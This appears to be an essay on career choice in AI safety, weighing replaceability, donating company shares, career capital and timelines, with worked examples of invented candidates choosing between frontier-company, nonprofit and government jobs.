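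Recruiters often report large gaps between the best candidate and the next. One recruiter with more than six years at a nonprofit could not remember the top two candidates ever being indistinguishable, and guessed that the best might be twice as useful as the second. But recruiters rarely find out how the people they rejected would have done.

How easily an AI safety employer could replace you probably depends most on your seniority. The people MATS Research interviewed described plenty of talented beginners and too few senior researchers to supervise them. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* likewise found that employers most lacked people who could lead work independently. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published evidence on hiring, fellowships alone will turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, roughly twice as many as the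 whole field employed full time in 2025. Research managers and heads of operations are much harder to find. Some general posts attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the requirements.

A beginner should usually assume that someone similar would take the job if they turned it down, but a person who can run a team should not assume this. Much of the evidence comes from organisations that train people for the field, and the review found almost nothing recent about hiring in policy.

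### Where the formula can mislead

The formula subtracts one uncertain number from another. If the estimates of 10 and 9 could each be wrong by 2 in either direction, the difference could be anything from −3 to 5, so writing it as "1" hides the uncertainty.

A safer approach is to change each number by a third, one at a time, and check whether the same offer stays ahead. In the first example, the nonprofit stays ahead every time. In the example where the runner-up produces 4 units at AISI, the leading offer does not always stay ahead, so the researcher should decide on other grounds.

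80,000 Hours did much to popularise replaceability among its readers, but in 2015 it apologised for sometimes oversimplifying it. It had suggested at times that a person's direct impact was typically near zero, and it feared this had put people off useful jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours. It now advises anyone who can't investigate a particular case to consider whether the organisation does valuable work, whether the job suits them and what they would learn.

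Fit can matter more than anything else in the formula. The figure of 10 applies only to one person in one job. A brilliant programmer who dreads meetings might produce 10 units building monitors but only 2 advising a minister, even a very important one. People are poor judges of their fit for work they have never done, so a work trial, or a week spent helping someone who already has the job, is better evidence than more time spent refining the estimates.

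The formula also leaves out how a recruit affects the organisation's growth. A senior researcher who supervises three juniors, each producing 2 units, adds 6 units beyond her own work if the nonprofit couldn't have hired them without her. A good head of operations may do no research but enable the organisation to hire several researchers. Beginners have the opposite effect at first. If training one takes a fifth of the time of a researcher who produces 10 units, the organisation loses 2 units a year until the beginner needs less help.

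The runner-up's next job also has a runner-up. If he takes a place at AISI from someone nearly as good, he adds much less than 4 units there, and that person then goes somewhere else. Nobody can follow this chain very far, but one or two steps are enough to tell whether the person freed for other work is likely to do something useful.

### Whether Anthropic already has too many safety people

Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith considered the objection that the company was already taking too much of the field's talent. Part of this objection is about diminishing returns. The first people on a safety team take the most valuable projects, and later recruits share the remaining projects, the computing power and the managers' attention. If a company's hundredth safety researcher adds 3 units of value and a nonprofit's tenth adds 6, the field gains 3 units when one person moves from the company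 to the nonprofit, even if the company's team achieves far more in total.

Carlsmith also listed dangers that grow as more AI safety workers join the same company. The workers may come to think alike and hesitate to criticise the company, and the whole field would suffer if the company failed or changed course. These dangers would remain even if every new recruit had plenty to do.

He replied that Anthropic was a notably better place than anywhere else for the work he wanted to do, on how Claude should behave. He also saw some advantage in having many colleagues who shared his concerns. Beyond that, he accepted that he would add to the concentration.

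Carlsmith's reply is good for someone with rare skills and a job that hardly exists elsewhere, but it doesn't help an evaluator who could do similar work at METR or AISI. He also thought the concern was a reason for safety researchers to compare Anthropic carefully with other employers. His point about colleagues is weaker, because one more person makes little difference to the others on a team that is already large.

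The objection looks less serious given that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 safety staff between them, by the count in Olson's column, a small part of the field. But that count doesn't show how many of those people could lead a team. If other employers lack senior researchers, 20 of them moving to one company could do more damage than 200 beginners. In that case, the objection is strongest for senior researchers, whom Anthropic would also most like to hire.

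### Taking the company job and giving away the extra pay

Someone who doubts that a company job does much good directly may still take it and donate the extra pay. 80,000 Hours argued in 2015 that donations are harder to replace than work. Few people give away 30% of their income, so the money would probably not have reached charity without that donor, but someone else could have done much of the donor's job. Donors can also switch to a more urgent cause within a day.

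The argument was stronger when money was scarce. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its share donation programme. They have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, to which the company would add about $53 billion at $95 a share. Much of this will go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. But if only 1% of the $76 billion went to AI safety, it could employ 1,900 people for a year at $400,000 each, more than the whole field had in 2025.

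*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many Anthropic employees have to wait until next spring to give away most of their shares. Some of the shares will then go into donor-advised funds, which are accounts for charitable giving with no deadline for paying the money out. Somebody also has to choose which projects to fund, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants for AI safety. Good proposals already go unfunded because nobody has time to assess them, so more donations alone wouldn't get them funded.

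In the earlier example of three offers, the company and the nonprofit offered the researcher the same salary, but the company added $1 million in shares over four years. Canelakes reports that Anthropic matches newer employees' pledges one for one. If the match covered a quarter of her shares and she gave all of them away, charities would receive $1.25 million, or $312,500 a year before any tax. That would pay about three-quarters of one $400,000 salary.

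Her gift would replace her at a nonprofit only if the nonprofit could hire someone as good with the money. METR couldn't use it at all, because it refuses such donations. In one online discussion of hiring, a participant said they knew of at least one organisation that would rather have a very good candidate than considerably more than $500,000. That is a single report, but any candidate can ask the nonprofit that has made her an offer whether it would rather have her or the money. If it would prefer $312,500 a year, the company job looks much better.

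Donations do more good where lack of money is the main obstacle. American private foundations face tight legal limits on paying for lobbying, so an individual who donates to a campaign for AI regulation may be funding work that the largest donors can't. A good nonprofit that has just rejected three strong applicants because it couldn't afford to hire them would also be a sensible choice.

Anyone relying on this justification should commit the money early, because an employee who plans to give eventually will have the same job and the same conflict of interest as a colleague who plans to keep everything. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Even the pledges of Anthropic's founders are not legally binding, according to the company's filing.

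### Taking the company job to prepare for another one

Career capital means the skills, contacts, reputation and savings that make later work more effective. 80,000 Hours considers frontier companies among the best places to build it for AI safety, and thinks career capital can matter more than direct impact for people starting out, who can't yet do very much.

Some of what a company teaches isn't available elsewhere. A safety filter in a product has to block dangerous answers without making the model worse at programming or following instructions, and MATS Research reports that people can't study this trade-off from outside. In policy, experience inside government is scarce. Hiring managers told MATS Research that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how officials make rules, and that reading doesn't teach them this. Working on a company's policy team teaches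 people how a ministry works only indirectly.

A company job can also make a later move harder. Unvested shares are a reason to stay, and 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may be wary of someone who used to work at a frontier company.

#### How many people move on

The plan depends on leaving, and there seems to be no public count of how many people do. The moves by Leung, Benton and Engels show only that leaving is possible. A review of fellowship alumni recorded where people worked at one moment, so it couldn't show who had moved. To measure the rate, someone would have to list everybody who joined a company in a given year, such as 2023, with a plan to leave, and find out where they are now. Until someone does, a candidate should treat her own departure as uncertain.

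#### How much time there is

Waiting is a worse choice if there is little time before AI becomes very dangerous or can do most safety research itself. Suppose a researcher could produce 6 units a year at a nonprofit now, or spend three years at a company, where she would make a difference of 2 units a year, and then produce 10 a year at the nonprofit. After six years, both plans yield 36 units. If she has ten years, starting at the company is better, by 76 units to 60, but if she has only four, going straight to the nonprofit is better, by 24 to 16.

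Those figures apply if she leaves on schedule. If she stayed at the company for all ten years, she would make a difference of only 20 units, so the plan is worth following only if her chance of leaving is above about 71%.

Some preparation can be worthwhile even on a short timeline. If she spent one year training and produced only 2 units that year, but her yearly output then rose from 6 to 10, she would produce 32 units over four years instead of 24. She may not need a company job to get that training. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), which drew on 38 leaders of organisations in the field, BlueDot's courses came up most often among training programmes, followed by the Talos Fellowship and MATS.

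The kind of skill a job teaches also matters. The organisations that MATS Research interviewed expect to need fewer junior people to carry out technical work within two to five years, because AI agents will do more of it. Someone who spends three years running other people's experiments could end up with skills that few employers need, even if they worked somewhere famous.

### Three people with two offers each

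These people are invented, and so are their numbers. Each has already judged that both jobs would do some good.

#### A new machine learning engineer

Owen has a degree and has just finished a fellowship. A frontier company offers him a job on the team that builds monitors and shutdown systems for its agents, as one of ten junior engineers it is hiring at the same time. A nonprofit with eight staff offers him a research post, but its only senior researcher already supervises four people.

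At the company he would produce 3 units in his first year, and the eleventh applicant would produce 2.9. The nonprofit also has other applicants as good as he is. He would make almost no immediate difference at either place, so he should choose the job that would teach him more.

Owen should join the company. Monitoring and containment are useful even if its leaders are careless, and he would work beside engineers who can correct him. Having such colleagues matters more now that AI writes so much code. MATS Research heard that experienced engineers notice when AI-generated code has a bad design, while junior ones often accept it and build something that others have to rewrite. Owen should set a date, perhaps two years away, to compare the job with others again, and keep his spending low enough that he can afford to leave.

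This advice would be reversed if a senior researcher at the nonprofit had several hours a week to supervise him. He could learn to choose good research questions, which employers find especially hard to teach, and he would have no unvested shares to lose by leaving.

#### A senior evaluations researcher

Hanna has tested models for six years and has managed a small team. A frontier company wants her for its evaluations group. A nonprofit evaluator wants her to lead a project, and has been trying to fill the post for nine months.

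If she took the company job, she would produce 10 units there and the runner-up would produce 3 at a university, for a total of 13. If she turned it down, he would take it and produce 8, so she would make a difference of 5. At the nonprofit she would produce 8 units and could supervise two junior researchers whom it can't otherwise hire, each of whom would produce 2. Nobody would replace her there if she turned the job down, so she would make a difference of 12.

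Hanna should join the nonprofit, because it would still be slightly ahead even if she had overestimated its figure by a factor of two. She would give up the company's shares, which is a real sacrifice for someone with a family, but the two salaries are close.

This recommendation depends on the nonprofit having access to unreleased models. If its agreements with the companies have lapsed, she would be testing models the public already uses, and the value of the project might fall from 12 units to 4. She should ask to see what the agreements allow before she accepts.

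#### A policy specialist

Marek is a Polish lawyer who has spent five years on technology law and understands how companies test models. A frontier company offers him a job writing its procedures for complying with the EU's AI Act. The EU AI Office offers him a job enforcing the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

Marek would produce 5 units a year at the company, and the runner-up would produce 4.5, since many people at law firms write compliance procedures. At the Office, Marek would produce 6 units a year. If he declined, the Office would take another six months to find someone, who would produce 2 units in the first year and 4 in each later year. Marek's difference at the Office is therefore 4 units in the first year and 2 in each later year, compared with 0.5 a year at the company.

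He should take the government job if he can live on the salary. It would also give him the government experience that policy employers say they are short of, and moving to a company or nonprofit later would be easier than getting that experience at one.

Most of the Office's responsibilities have nothing to do with dangerous models. If it planned to assign him to one of those responsibilities, the company would be the better choice, because there he would at least work on the rules for releasing a frontier model. He should get the Office to state in writing which unit he would join and what his first cases would be.

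### Signs after a year that the choice was wrong

By the end of the first year, it is possible to check some of the guesses behind the choice. A researcher who joined a company because she thought it would struggle to replace her can look at what happened to similar vacancies on her team. If the company filled them within two weeks with people as good as she is, she probably overestimated the difference she makes. If the nonprofit post she turned down is still empty, it may be worth calling the nonprofit to ask about it.

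She should also be able to name something that an employer, a regulator or another researcher did differently because of her work. Research can take longer than a year to produce a result, so an unfinished project is not necessarily a bad sign. It is a worse sign if she has finished the project and nobody who could use it has asked to see it. In government, the equivalent sign is a year of reports that no minister or company has acted on. At a nonprofit, it may be that a company has refused to renew the nonprofit's access.

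The job itself may have changed. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other roles instead, and people can also be moved to other work after they join. An engineer hired for safety work who agreed to help with a product launch for a month, and is still working on the product months later, no longer has a safety role, even if the contract still describes it as one.

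People who took a job to prepare for something later can check whether they are getting closer to it. Someone who meant to give away the extra pay should have donated or pledged some of it by now. Someone who meant to learn should be able to do something she couldn't do a year ago, and should still be able to live on what her next employer pays. Putting off a planned departure until the next batch of shares vests is a bad sign, because another batch will follow.

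Any one of these signs is a good reason to ask the manager for different work. If nothing has changed after three months, it is time to apply elsewhere while still earning a salary.
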